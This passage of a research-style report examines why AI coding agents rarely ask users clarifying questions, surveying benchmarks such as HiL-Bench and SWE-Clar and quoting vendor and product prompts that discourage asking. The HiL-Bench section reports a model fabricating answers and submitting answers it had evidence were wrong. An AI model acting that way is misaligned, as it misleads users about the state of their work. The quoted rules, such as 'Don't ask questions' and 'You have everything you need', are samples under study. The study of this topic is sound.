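Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that even light human feedback helps a lot. It probably does, but less than half of the improvement can have come from questions asked during the work. The user with the written plan added 35 correct answers, and Magentic-UI asked for help on only about 16 questions. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, about 19 of the added answers must have come from something else, such as comments on the plan or the 18% of questions where the user gave the final answer. The stronger model added 20 correct answers, with requests for help on 7 questions.

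The authors also call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. I think a real user may also have less to offer. One GAIA question is to compute a check digit from the catalogue number of an order of fungi, and somebody who needs an agent for that is unlikely to have a worked plan for it. Questions like this are also fairly completely specified and have a single correct answer, so the experiment measures help with hard problems and provides much less evidence about finding out what someone wants.

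In a small study with 12 real users, five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and one suggested that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about budget and diet. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its simulated user

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, lets the agent ask questions, which the original benchmark did not. Its 108 tasks are also much longer, taking a person a median of about 1.6 hours. When a task requires information the agent can't find on the computer, the harness provides a simulated user who knows only certain facts about that task. In one example, the agent files an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an old report. If the evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting.

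The first results, from June 2026, suggest that models don't always ask the user even when they can. The paper lists as a common failure that models "guess rather than ask the user". The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of all tasks. On tasks that test whether an agent knows when to ask, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available partial credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. Only six tasks carry that label, so the difference could easily be luck, and an agent that never asks loses little of its overall score.

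Results also depend on which model plays the user. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes another team's harness for the same benchmark, used Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the model that helps with scoring. When the agent asks for information or authorisation, another copy of the same model answers instead of a person.

### Which prompts are public

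Xie and colleagues print OSWorld's original prompts in full, and OpenAI prints an example prompt for OSWorld and for each WebArena site it covers. Mozannar and colleagues print the text that governs when Magentic-UI may turn to the user. Most published scores come without such prompts. In Magentic-UI's comparison table, the highest GAIA score, 80.04%, belongs to Su Zero Ultra, which Mozannar and colleagues mark "no public info". *OSWORLD 2.0* quotes 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified without the instructions behind it, so a reader can't tell from the figure alone whether that model was free to ask the user.

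XLANG Lab requires anyone who wants a verified place on the OSWorld leaderboard to let its team run the agent and to disclose the agent's code. The team keeps the agents, including those for Claude and Operator, in a public folder called `mm_agents`. It built those two largely from the code of an earlier project, Computer Agent Arena, and from the vendors' usage examples. Harness code is therefore reused between projects, but XLANG Lab doesn't mention in its account whether any rule against asking the user was carried over. The 43.9% the team reported for Claude 4 Sonnet in July 2025 also reflects XLANG Lab's harness, which may differ from the one Anthropic uses for its own scores.

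## How much does the prompt change whether a model asks?

The same prompt can greatly change how often one model asks and have no effect on another. In a 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked a question on 19% of vague tasks, and on 91% when the prompt encouraged it more firmly to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when given the same encouragement.

The main experiments, from 2025 and 2026, add something to the harness, such as encouragement to ask, a question tool or a simulated user who can answer. None of them removes a rule against asking while leaving the rest of the harness unchanged, which would be the most direct test. They do test the rule's effect indirectly, because if the rule were the only thing stopping models from asking, models should ask good questions once the prompt invites them to and someone is there to answer.

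### Shortened issues and a simulated user

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a short summary, too vague for an agent to solve the issue from it. One summary reports that "a method" fails on byte input in Python 3, without naming the method. They then ran six models in OpenHands under three conditions:

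- **Full:** The agent gets the original issue, plus hints from the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask anything.
- **Hidden:** The agent gets only the summary and can't ask anything.
- **Interaction:** The agent gets the summary and an instruction to question a simulated user. GPT-4o plays the user and has the full issue, the hints and a list of the files that need changing.

The task prompt in the Hidden condition lists the same five steps as OpenHands' earlier SWE-bench prompt. It has no rule against asking and doesn't mention questions at all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that models almost never interacted with the user unless explicitly told to, even when the summary left out nearly everything. OpenHands' scripted reply can't explain this, because an agent only gets that reply after writing to the user.

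Answers helped every model. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The largest improvement over the Hidden condition was 74%. The shares of the full score overstate the value of the answers, since models also solved some issues from the summary alone. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 on only 100 of the issues to limit the cost, because it explored the code so extensively in the Hidden condition.

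The simulated user also knows which files to edit, which people who report bugs often don't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it obtained file locations and 38% of the others, but it obtained them for only 9% of issues. The summaries are vaguer than most real bug reports, which more often include code snippets and error messages.

#### Three levels of encouragement

The Interaction prompt tells the model that the user is holding back details, so the model doesn't have to notice that anything is missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested separately whether models notice missing details. They gave each model either a full issue or a summary, and one of three instructions. The neutral one asks for "concise, targeted questions" if critical details are missing. The moderate one tells the model to check carefully before starting and to skip questions only when it is absolutely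 sure. The strong one begins "Your success depends on having all relevant details". A good agent would ask questions about nearly all the summaries and almost none of the full issues.

| Model | Asked about a summary: neutral / moderate / strong | Asked about a full issue: neutral / moderate / strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 58% / 82% | 8% / 10% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 91% / 90% | 0% / 24% / 36% |
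| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 10% / 34% | 0% / 2% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 17% / 6% | 30% / 8% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 91% / 94% | 46% / 95% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The neutral instruction invites questions, so it encourages asking more than simply deleting a ban would. Even so, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked nothing on 81% of the summaries until the wording became firmer. Llama asked much more, but as often about complete issues as about vague ones, so the prompt didn't improve its judgement. Deepseek asked less the more the prompt encouraged it, and nobody has explained why. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it underrated any model that explored for longer before asking.

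Qwen 3 Coder is the clearest reason not to blame the prompt alone when a model doesn't ask. To include it in the comparison with a simulated user, the researchers had to add an opening phase in which it could only output questions. It then asked about six per task, more than any other model, and got the most information. But after the user told it where the relevant files were, it often searched for them again, as if following a fixed routine for SWE-bench tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect its training is the cause, which is plausible, though they infer this from its behaviour and not from its training data.

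These scores are out of date, since the newest of the six models came out in mid-2025. Later studies use newer models and harder tests of judgement.

### HiL-Bench: gaps that an agent can't guess

On SWE-bench, an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores the same as one that asks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from April 2026, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried to remove this reward for lucky guesses. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks. In each task, human annotators removed three to five pieces of information or made them unclear, creating 1,131 "blockers" in total.

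In 42% of cases, information is missing, such as the definition of "quick" in a database question about the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22% contain contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

Independent reviewers checked every task over five or six rounds. They rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a default of three retries, or that an agent could resolve by searching the files. Each task also had to pass two automatic tests. Reference models without a question tool had to solve it no more than 5% of the time, and at least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time once it had all the missing information.

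Agents ask questions through a tool called `ask_human()`. The tool uses another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets one of the blockers, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It rejects overly broad questions, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one. When the researchers compared its decisions with human labels, they found that the tool accepted 91% of the valid questions.

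The models ran in SWE-agent with a system prompt that was close to the opposite of a rule against asking. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench* leaderboard page, the prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and instructs it to use the tool for asking that person about anything it can't resolve from its environment.

#### How Ask-F1 works

A pass rate alone would reward an agent for asking about everything. Elfeki and colleagues therefore also score the questions, using two quantities:

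- **Precision** is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker.
- **Recall** is the share of the blockers that the agent resolves by asking.

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which is far too high for an agent that wasted 46 questions. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

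Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match what a user wants. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex has a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 (33.2% against 29.9%) because it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but Opus resolved more blockers and solved more tasks. A user who minds a wrong result more than an unnecessary question would prefer Opus.

#### What the models did

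The paper reports pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and domain | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, with `ask_human()` | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
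| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |

Across both domains, these models solved 75–89% of tasks when they had full information and 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. The researchers later gave rounder figures of 80–90% and around 30%.

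The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in only about 14% of attempts, and would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. This is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% on databases, so a model can ask quite well and still fail most tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex, however, asked too few questions, only one or two in tasks with almost four blockers.

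The researchers also classified more than 3,600 failures with the help of another model. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that it was in trouble but didn't act on it. On database tasks with the question tool available, it pursued the wrong goal or made something up in 20 of the failures. In eight of those, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway. A prompt that permits questions doesn't help much when a model fails to notice a problem, or notices one and doesn't act on it.

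A model usually has to do some work before it notices that information is missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description and `ask_human()` but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent told to ask everything at the start would therefore miss most of these blockers, at least if it can't investigate first.

#### Newer models in the same harness

The figure of about 30% is out of date. On Scale Labs' leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3%, and GPT-5.3 Codex is last with 4.3%. The table appears to show pass@3. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% there, well above the 24% in the paper, so the set-up or scoring has probably changed. The leaderboard scores are therefore best compared with one another rather than with the paper's.

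Nearly all of these models run in SWE-agent with the same tools and the same invitation to ask, so the prompt can't explain a range from 4% to 80%. Differences in coding ability can't explain most of it either, because the older models already solved most of the tasks when they had full information. Developers may have trained newer models for this sort of test, and 200 of the 300 tasks are public, but that would still be a change in the model rather than the prompt. Elfeki and colleagues had already shown that training could improve a small model's questions.

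### Tuning the instructions in Codex and Claude Code

In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in four harnesses that people use for work: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-source OpenCode with GLM-5.1. The first three have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, and the team added one to OpenCode.

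With default instructions, Codex reached 7% pass@3 and Claude Code 3%. The agents seldom used their question tools, which Trinh and colleagues attribute partly to "the scaffold severely discouraging or preventing escalation during implementation", where escalation means asking a person for help. They say these harnesses are more open to questions during planning. They don't identify which harness discourages or prevents escalation or quote its instructions, but the remark is direct evidence that product harnesses, and not only benchmark harnesses, discourage or prevent questions.

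The same two models do much better in SWE-agent, where GPT-5.5 scores 39.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 41.7% on the Scale Labs leaderboard. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scoring may differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. The gap suggests that the products' default set-ups suppressed questions the models were able to ask.

#### "MUST ask" and the ban on inference

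Trinh and colleagues then tried to get as many useful questions as possible out of each harness. They wrote a skill file (instructions for a particular kind of work) about when and how to ask, and reinforced it in the system prompt. Three of the harnesses already had their own question tools, and the researchers gave these a second one, `ask_human()`, hoping to avoid any restrictions on the built-in tool. The best results were 53% for Codex and 15% for Claude Code.

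All the harnesses improved, and those with two question tools used the new one much more effectively than their own. This may be because the default prompts discourage a particular tool, and the discouragement doesn't carry over to one with a different name. But the tools and the instructions changed together, so we can't tell how much of Codex's 46-point gain came from the wording.

The original version of the skill file let an agent skip a question if it believed it could find the answer in the codebase. The team replaced this with a rule that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". After this change, Claude Code's pass@3 rose by 22%. This must be a relative increase, because its best score was only 15%, so the gain was probably two or three percentage points. Codex didn't benefit, because it already asked about as many questions as it was going to.

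Another version kept the strict rule but added that the agent "MUST ask" and warned that it would otherwise fail the task. This version took Codex from 7% to 53%, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%, lower than its best result. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Codex responds to orders to ask, while Claude Code depends more on whether it is allowed to infer the answer itself.

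GPT-5.5 asked nearly ten times as many questions in Codex once the team changed the set-up, so the original set-up was the main reason it asked so few. The low score in Claude Code after tuning is harder to interpret. It could come from Claude Opus 4.7 itself, but the team added its guidance to the existing harness, so any default instruction against asking may have remained and conflicted with the new guidance. The model scored much higher in SWE-agent, which makes a conflict in the prompt the more likely explanation.

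Neither version would be a good default for a product. The code doesn't answer the question in the export ticket from earlier, so the agent should ask. But if the repository contained a page of instructions for the London office that gave the date format, an agent under the strict rule would still have to ask. The rule works on HiL-Bench because the annotators made sure the files didn't contain the answers. Similarly, "you will fail this task if you do not ask" is true of HiL-Bench but wouldn't be true of most everyday jobs.

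### Same tools, different instructions

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the instructions. It turns the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into conversations. Each begins with a short request that leaves out key details, and Llama 3.3 70B simulates the user, answering the agent's questions using the full issue. Every agent has the same tools, including `message_user`, so for a given model only the agent's instructions differ.

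King and Flanigan compared three sets of instructions. The first was standard OpenHands. The second was a version of OpenHands that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had designed to resolve ambiguity by asking. The third, King and Flanigan's own, has the agent write down what it needs to know, such as the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug, and mark each item as unknown until the user supplies it.

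| Model | Standard OpenHands | Instructions to resolve ambiguity | List of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Average tasks solved | 32.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |

Standard OpenHands rarely asked for information, even when it had a tool for asking and a user willing to answer. Better instructions raised the average score by 11 to 14 points. GPT-5-mini gained about 20 to 25 points, while the small Qwen model gained only two from instructions to resolve ambiguity. Some of the gain may come from better planning, because the instructions also organise the agent's work. But each model solved the most tasks with the instructions that made it ask for information most often.

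More conversation didn't always help. GPT-5 solved more problems with the list of unknowns than under the instructions to resolve ambiguity, though it exchanged fewer turns with the user (11.9 versus 17.1). On one problem that takes under 15 minutes to fix, it sent the user a long list of questions and got answers to two. It never followed up on an unanswered question about improper inputs, and its solution ignored those inputs when it should have raised an error. GPT-5-mini asked two clear questions about the same problem. In 23–34% of its conversations, Devstral, by contrast, ran out of steps without ever replying to the user.

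#### When the user is "not available"

In another test, King and Flanigan kept the instructions with the list of unknowns but answered every message after the opening request with "the user is not available," which closely resembles a benchmark's scripted reply. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini fell from 68% to 40%, GPT-5 from 58% to 44%, Qwen 3 Coder from 38% to 26% and Devstral from 42% to 32%.

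OpenHands could have used a truthful reply like this instead of its ban. The agents still did much worse because they lacked the answers. In a harness where nobody can answer, rewording the ban would make the prompt more truthful but wouldn't give the agent the information it needs. The drops for the two weaker models were only five or six tasks each, so their exact sizes aren't reliable.

### When the prompt requires questions

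*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in encouraging questions. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request for new software and can inspect the supplied files and question a simulated client. A second model checks the client's replies for mistakes before the agent sees them. The agent decides when it has asked enough, then builds the software without further contact.

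The instructions require the agent to clarify critical details, so the experiment can't show what a ban does. It does show how much access to answers matters:

| Model | No client | Questions before coding | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The client's answers raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 43 points and GLM-5.3 Flash's by 34. The gains were larger than on the SWE-bench tasks, probably because it is harder to work out from existing files what a client wants from new software. The agents also had to learn from the client how the software should be invoked and what its output should look like, and the tests depend on such details.

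Timing mattered too. When Li and colleagues let the agents keep asking while they wrote code, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. They tentatively suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. This partly supports harnesses that allow questions during planning and discourage them later, a design that Trinh and colleagues criticise. But the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the files before they finished asking, and HiL-Bench suggests that a planning stage without such inspection would miss most of the gaps.

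Li and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a client available to answer unlimited questions. The agents stopped asking early. When they chose to start coding, the client had fully revealed an average of only 34–54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The prompt told them not to open with a generic questionnaire, which may have prevented a few questions, but it also told them to check that the inputs, outputs and expectations were clear. *CONTRA* (2026) similarly describes models often missing necessary questions when a method lets them decide whether to ask.

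## How did rules against asking get into coding products?

In April 2025, OpenAI published the prompt behind its highest SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-4.1 and told developers they could use the same pattern for any agent. A community prompt for GitHub Copilot copies it almost word for word, and the prompt for Cursor's command-line agent includes two sentences from OpenAI's accompanying advice. Most of this shared text tells the model to keep working until the job is done. Some products have outright rules against asking questions. Those rules are harder to trace, and developers may well have written them independently.

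### OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, recommends three reminders for every agent prompt:

- **Persistence:** The model should "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and end its turn only when it is sure of the solution.
- **Tool use:** If the model is unsure about the code, it should read the files instead of guessing.
- **Planning (optional):** The model should plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

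None of them mentions asking the user anything. OpenAI says the persistence reminder is there to keep the model from handing back control too early. The tool-use reminder forbids guessing, but only about things the model can check in the files. An agent working on the export ticket from earlier could follow that reminder and still have to guess whether the dates should be day-first.

OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score by "close to 20%". It found that prompting the model to plan raised the pass rate by 4%, but it gives no separate figure for persistence or tool use, so we can't tell how much persistence contributed. It also doesn't say whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's harness. If that score was with the reminders, the score without them was about 46% for a relative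 gain, or about 35% for a gain in points.

The benchmark probably also overstates how much persistence helps a user. A model that stops halfway through a SWE-bench task to describe its next step is likely to fail, because nobody is there to tell it to continue. In a product, the user can type "yes" and the model will continue after a delay of perhaps a minute.

#### The published SWE-bench prompt

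The guide also includes the full prompt that OpenAI used for its best score. This prompt is much firmer than the reminders and tells the model to "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem". It says that everything the model needs is in a folder called `/testbed`, and continues, "I want you to fully solve this autonomously before coming back to me." It also mentions the hidden tests that the solution must pass.

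These statements suit SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI had screened out most tasks with missing information, so a model usually had what it needed. The requests that people type into a coding product aren't screened this way, but OpenAI introduces the prompt by saying that its general pattern "can be used for any agentic task".

The guide ends this part with a sample run in which the whole bug report is "Bug: Typerror...". GPT-4.1 replies that this is "too vague for me to start debugging right away" and lists what it needs, including the exact error message and the file where it occurred. It then lists the contents of `/testbed` to look for clues. A person would probably write back to the sender instead. Searching the folder without more details is worthwhile only if it contains a failing test.

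### GPT-5 and the rule against clarifying

OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 was meant to keep the model from quitting early. Its *GPT 5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, also offers a block of text for developers who want more autonomy and fewer clarifying questions. The block opens with the two persistence sentences from the GPT-4.1 guide and adds "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". It tells the model to research or deduce the most reasonable approach instead.

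OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a short list of tips, contains the plainest version of the rule: "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The model is meant to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user afterwards. The stated reason is that the model can always adjust later. This reasoning works for an edit to a local file, but poorly for an email the agent has already sent. It also depends on the user reading the model's note about the assumption.

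OpenAI didn't present this as the right rule for every product. The tip is about controlling how eager the agent is, and it also suggests telling the model when to check in with the user. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT 5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, the full guide recommends handing control back to the user more readily for payments than for searches, and being more cautious about deleting files. But the example on the tip sheet has no exceptions, so a developer who copied only the example would get an absolute ban on asking.

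#### "Extremely biased for action"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (13 November 2025) has a new block called `solution_persistence`. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.1 could end long tasks before finishing them, and wrote the block to prevent this and unnecessary follow-up questions. The block tells the model to act as an autonomous senior pair-programmer and carry a change through to testing without waiting for further prompts. If an instruction is "somewhat ambiguous on intent", the model should go ahead and make the change. If the user asks whether to do something and the answer is yes, the model should do it.

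This block no longer includes the ban on clarifying assumptions, but a model that follows it would still ask very little. For example, a user who writes "Should we switch the export to day-first dates?" might want an opinion, but the model would treat the question as an order.

The same guide takes the opposite approach to restaurant bookings. In an example tool description, OpenAI tells the model not to guess the customer's name or the time, and to ask for whichever is missing. The distinction makes some sense, since a coding agent can search the files for an answer and a booking agent has nowhere to look. But for some coding requests, including the export ticket, the answer isn't in the files, and the advice for coding agents doesn't cover them.

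The guide also contains a line from OpenAI's prompt for Tau bench, a benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. The line repeats the persistence sentence from GPT-4.1, then tells the model to finish only once the user has confirmed they're done. A prompt can therefore tell a model to persist and still have it talk with the user.

### OpenAI's later guides

OpenAI moved away from absolute rules in 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from April, advises developers to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for cases such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, including when to ask for clarification, it recommends decision rules instead. One sample prompt tells the model to ask the user a narrow question if guessing could substantially change the answer or "create meaningful risk", and otherwise to carry on.

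For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned about the opposite mistake. Its guidance, which *Using GPT-6* retains for users of the older model, says that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can cause needless permission requests. OpenAI recommends a short policy that lets the model edit and test local files freely but requires confirmation for purchases, destructive actions and changes outside the user's machine. It also advises developers to tell the model separately when an important ambiguity calls for a question.

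OpenAI also reports that shorter system prompts raised its scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs. A year earlier, it had credited extra instructions with a gain of nearly 20%. These results are a good reason to retest old persistence instructions before using them with a new model. They aren't evidence against those instructions in particular, because the figures come from different models and tests, and OpenAI doesn't identify the lines it removed.

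#### A model that asks more

GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, asks for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. OpenAI explains in *Using GPT-6* that this is deliberate, and that the model is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI concedes that the model may therefore stop when the user expected it to continue, and provides prompts to make it more autonomous. Persistence instructions, which in GPT-4.1 corrected a chatbot's tendency to reply too soon, now partly undo a behaviour that OpenAI wanted.

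One of these prompts delays questions instead of forbidding them. It tells the model to first do all the work it already has authority to do, so that the user can respond to something concrete. This would work well for the export ticket. The agent would change the format to 2026-03-04, show the user a sample file, and learn from one reply that London needs 04/03/2026. It would work badly if the missing detail, such as which database a new application should use, determined everything else, because the user might have to reject hours of work.

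The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, keeps the instructions to persist and to make reasonable assumptions, but now the assumptions have to be reversible and the model has to state them. Its sample prompt has no blanket ban on questions. It lets the model stop to clarify in four situations:

- The scope of the task changes significantly.
- The model is "concretely blocked".
- There is a decision the user needs to resolve.
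- The next action is irreversible or destructive.

The prompt's wording leaves the model to judge whether the date format is a decision for the user. The same prompt tells the model to make "routine" decisions itself, and a format is easy to change back, so the model could reasonably guess.

OpenAI also suggests giving GPT-6.2 a tool that asks a question without stopping work. The agent can continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. For the export ticket, it could ask about the format while writing code that accepts any format. Asking then delays the work much less, though the agent has to know which parts are safe to do first. Li and colleagues' results on SWE-Clar are a reason for caution, since their agents did worse when they could ask while coding.

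### What the product prompts contain

OpenAI's guides are advice, and a product's developers decide what goes in its prompts. In February 2026, the software cooperative nilenso compared the prompts of several terminal coding agents. The quotations below from the Codex, Cursor, Gemini and Claude Code prompts are from nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, and the companies have probably changed some of the wording since.

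#### Codex CLI and Cursor CLI

The "Autonomy and Persistence" section of the Codex prompt for GPT-5.2 repeats a sentence from the GPT-5.1 guide that begins "Persist until the task is fully handled end-to-end within the current turn". Two other passages tell the model to resolve the query autonomously before coming back to the user and to resolve any blockers itself. The prompt also tells the model to assume that the user wants it to change code unless they are clearly asking for a plan or an explanation.

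The quoted passages contain no rule against asking. nilenso nevertheless takes them to mean that the model should solve the problem itself "and not yield to the user", and a model could easily read them that way too. Trinh and colleagues found that Codex rarely asked anything under its default instructions, which is consistent with that reading, though they tested a newer model.

Codex has since made questions easier to answer. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a September version that lets the user answer questions while the agent works. New questions appear with a countdown timer, which disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing. The user can also skip a question.

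Cursor's prompt uses the two persistence sentences from the GPT-4.1 guide and adds its own rule: "State assumptions and continue; don't stop for approval unless you're blocked." Read literally, the rule restricts requests for permission. But "state assumptions and continue" also describes what a model should do instead of asking a clarifying question, so Cursor's wording is closer than Codex's to a rule against asking.

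#### Crush: a ban with exceptions

Crush, another terminal agent, has the bluntest wording. In a copy of its system prompt from November 2025, one of the "critical rules" is "Don't ask questions - search, read, decide, act." Much further down, the prompt allows the model to stop or ask the user in four cases:

- A business requirement is truly ambiguous.
- There are several valid approaches with big trade-offs.
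- The action could cause data loss.
- The model has tried everything and met a real blocking error.

The exceptions are sensible and cover much the same cases as OpenAI's four a year later. But according to the prompt, the critical rules "override everything else", which would cancel the exceptions if taken literally. A model will more likely try to reconcile the two passages, and different models may do so in different ways.

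The export ticket could qualify as an ambiguous business requirement. But the prompt also tells the model to settle matters by checking similar code and inferring from context, and here the similar code uses the wrong format. The model would then have little room to mention its guess, because Crush's prompt limits replies to four lines by default and tells the model to stop without explaining after it finishes the work. In the prompt's example of a request to add error handling, the model's whole final reply is "Done". OpenAI's tip for GPT-5 at least had the model document its assumption. Crush's prompt asks the model to mention important decisions only in longer replies, so after a small change like this one, the user may never learn that the agent guessed.

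#### Gemini CLI's two sets of rules

Google's Gemini CLI has different instructions depending on whether a person is present. In interactive mode, the model must confirm with the user before taking significant actions beyond the clear scope of the request. In non-interactive mode, the prompt reads "You are not to interact with the user", and the model should use its best judgement and avoid asking for more information.

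Separate rules for interactive and unattended use are better than one rule for both. An agent running in an overnight script doesn't wait for a reply, while an agent working with a user at the keyboard isn't barred from asking. However, the interactive rule is mainly about permission and doesn't clearly tell the model to ask when a request is vague.

#### Claude Code and AskUserQuestion

Claude Code's prompt has a section on asking questions during the work. It encourages the model to use the `AskUserQuestion` tool when it needs clarification, wants to check an assumption or is unsure about a decision. The tool's description includes gathering the user's preferences and offering a choice of direction. Claude Code thus treats an assumption as something to check with the user, where Cursor's prompt treats it as something to state before moving on. (Anthropic isn't consistent across all its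 prompts, and some tell Claude that the user is not watching.)

nilenso's author concludes that Codex optimises for completing tasks and Claude Code for the user's consent, while stressing that this is an interpretation. The author also saw differences in behaviour after running Claude Code with Codex's prompt, but gives no measurements.

A product can also encourage some questions while discouraging others. *Ask user*, from the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes a question tool for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user". The agent isn't supposed to use it for routine confirmation or anything it can work out from the request, the code or a sensible default. OpenClaw also withholds the tool from subagents.

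### Did the wording come from benchmarks?

*4.1 Beast Mode v3.1*, a community-written agent file in a collection for GitHub Copilot, was almost certainly adapted from OpenAI's published SWE-bench prompt. It starts with OpenAI's persistence sentence and then follows the SWE-bench prompt closely, including the line about solving the problem autonomously "before coming back to me". It also keeps the line that the model has everything it needs, but removes the reference to the `/testbed` folder, leaving only "You have everything you need to resolve this problem."

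The statement was originally about a benchmark, but it now applies to whatever the user types, where it is often false. It doesn't forbid questions, but a model that treats it as true has no reason to ask any. The same opening appears in Optum's *beastmode4.1*, an entry in a company catalogue of agents, which is listed for use with Claude and Codex as well as the code editor VS Code. Users have to choose both files themselves, so the files don't show what instructions Copilot or Claude Code gives a model by default.

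The evidence for the other prompts is more mixed:

| Prompt | Closest published text | What the match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| *4.1 Beast Mode v3.1* | OpenAI's SWE-bench prompt, nearly word for word | Copied from a benchmark prompt |
| Cursor CLI, from nilenso | Two sentences of the GPT-4.1 guide, word for word | Shared text, though not from the benchmark prompt itself |
| Codex CLI, from nilenso | A passage of the GPT-5.1 guide, word for word | One company reusing its own text |
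| Crush | A loose version of the persistence sentence; no match for "Don't ask questions" | Persistence probably borrowed, ban probably written separately |
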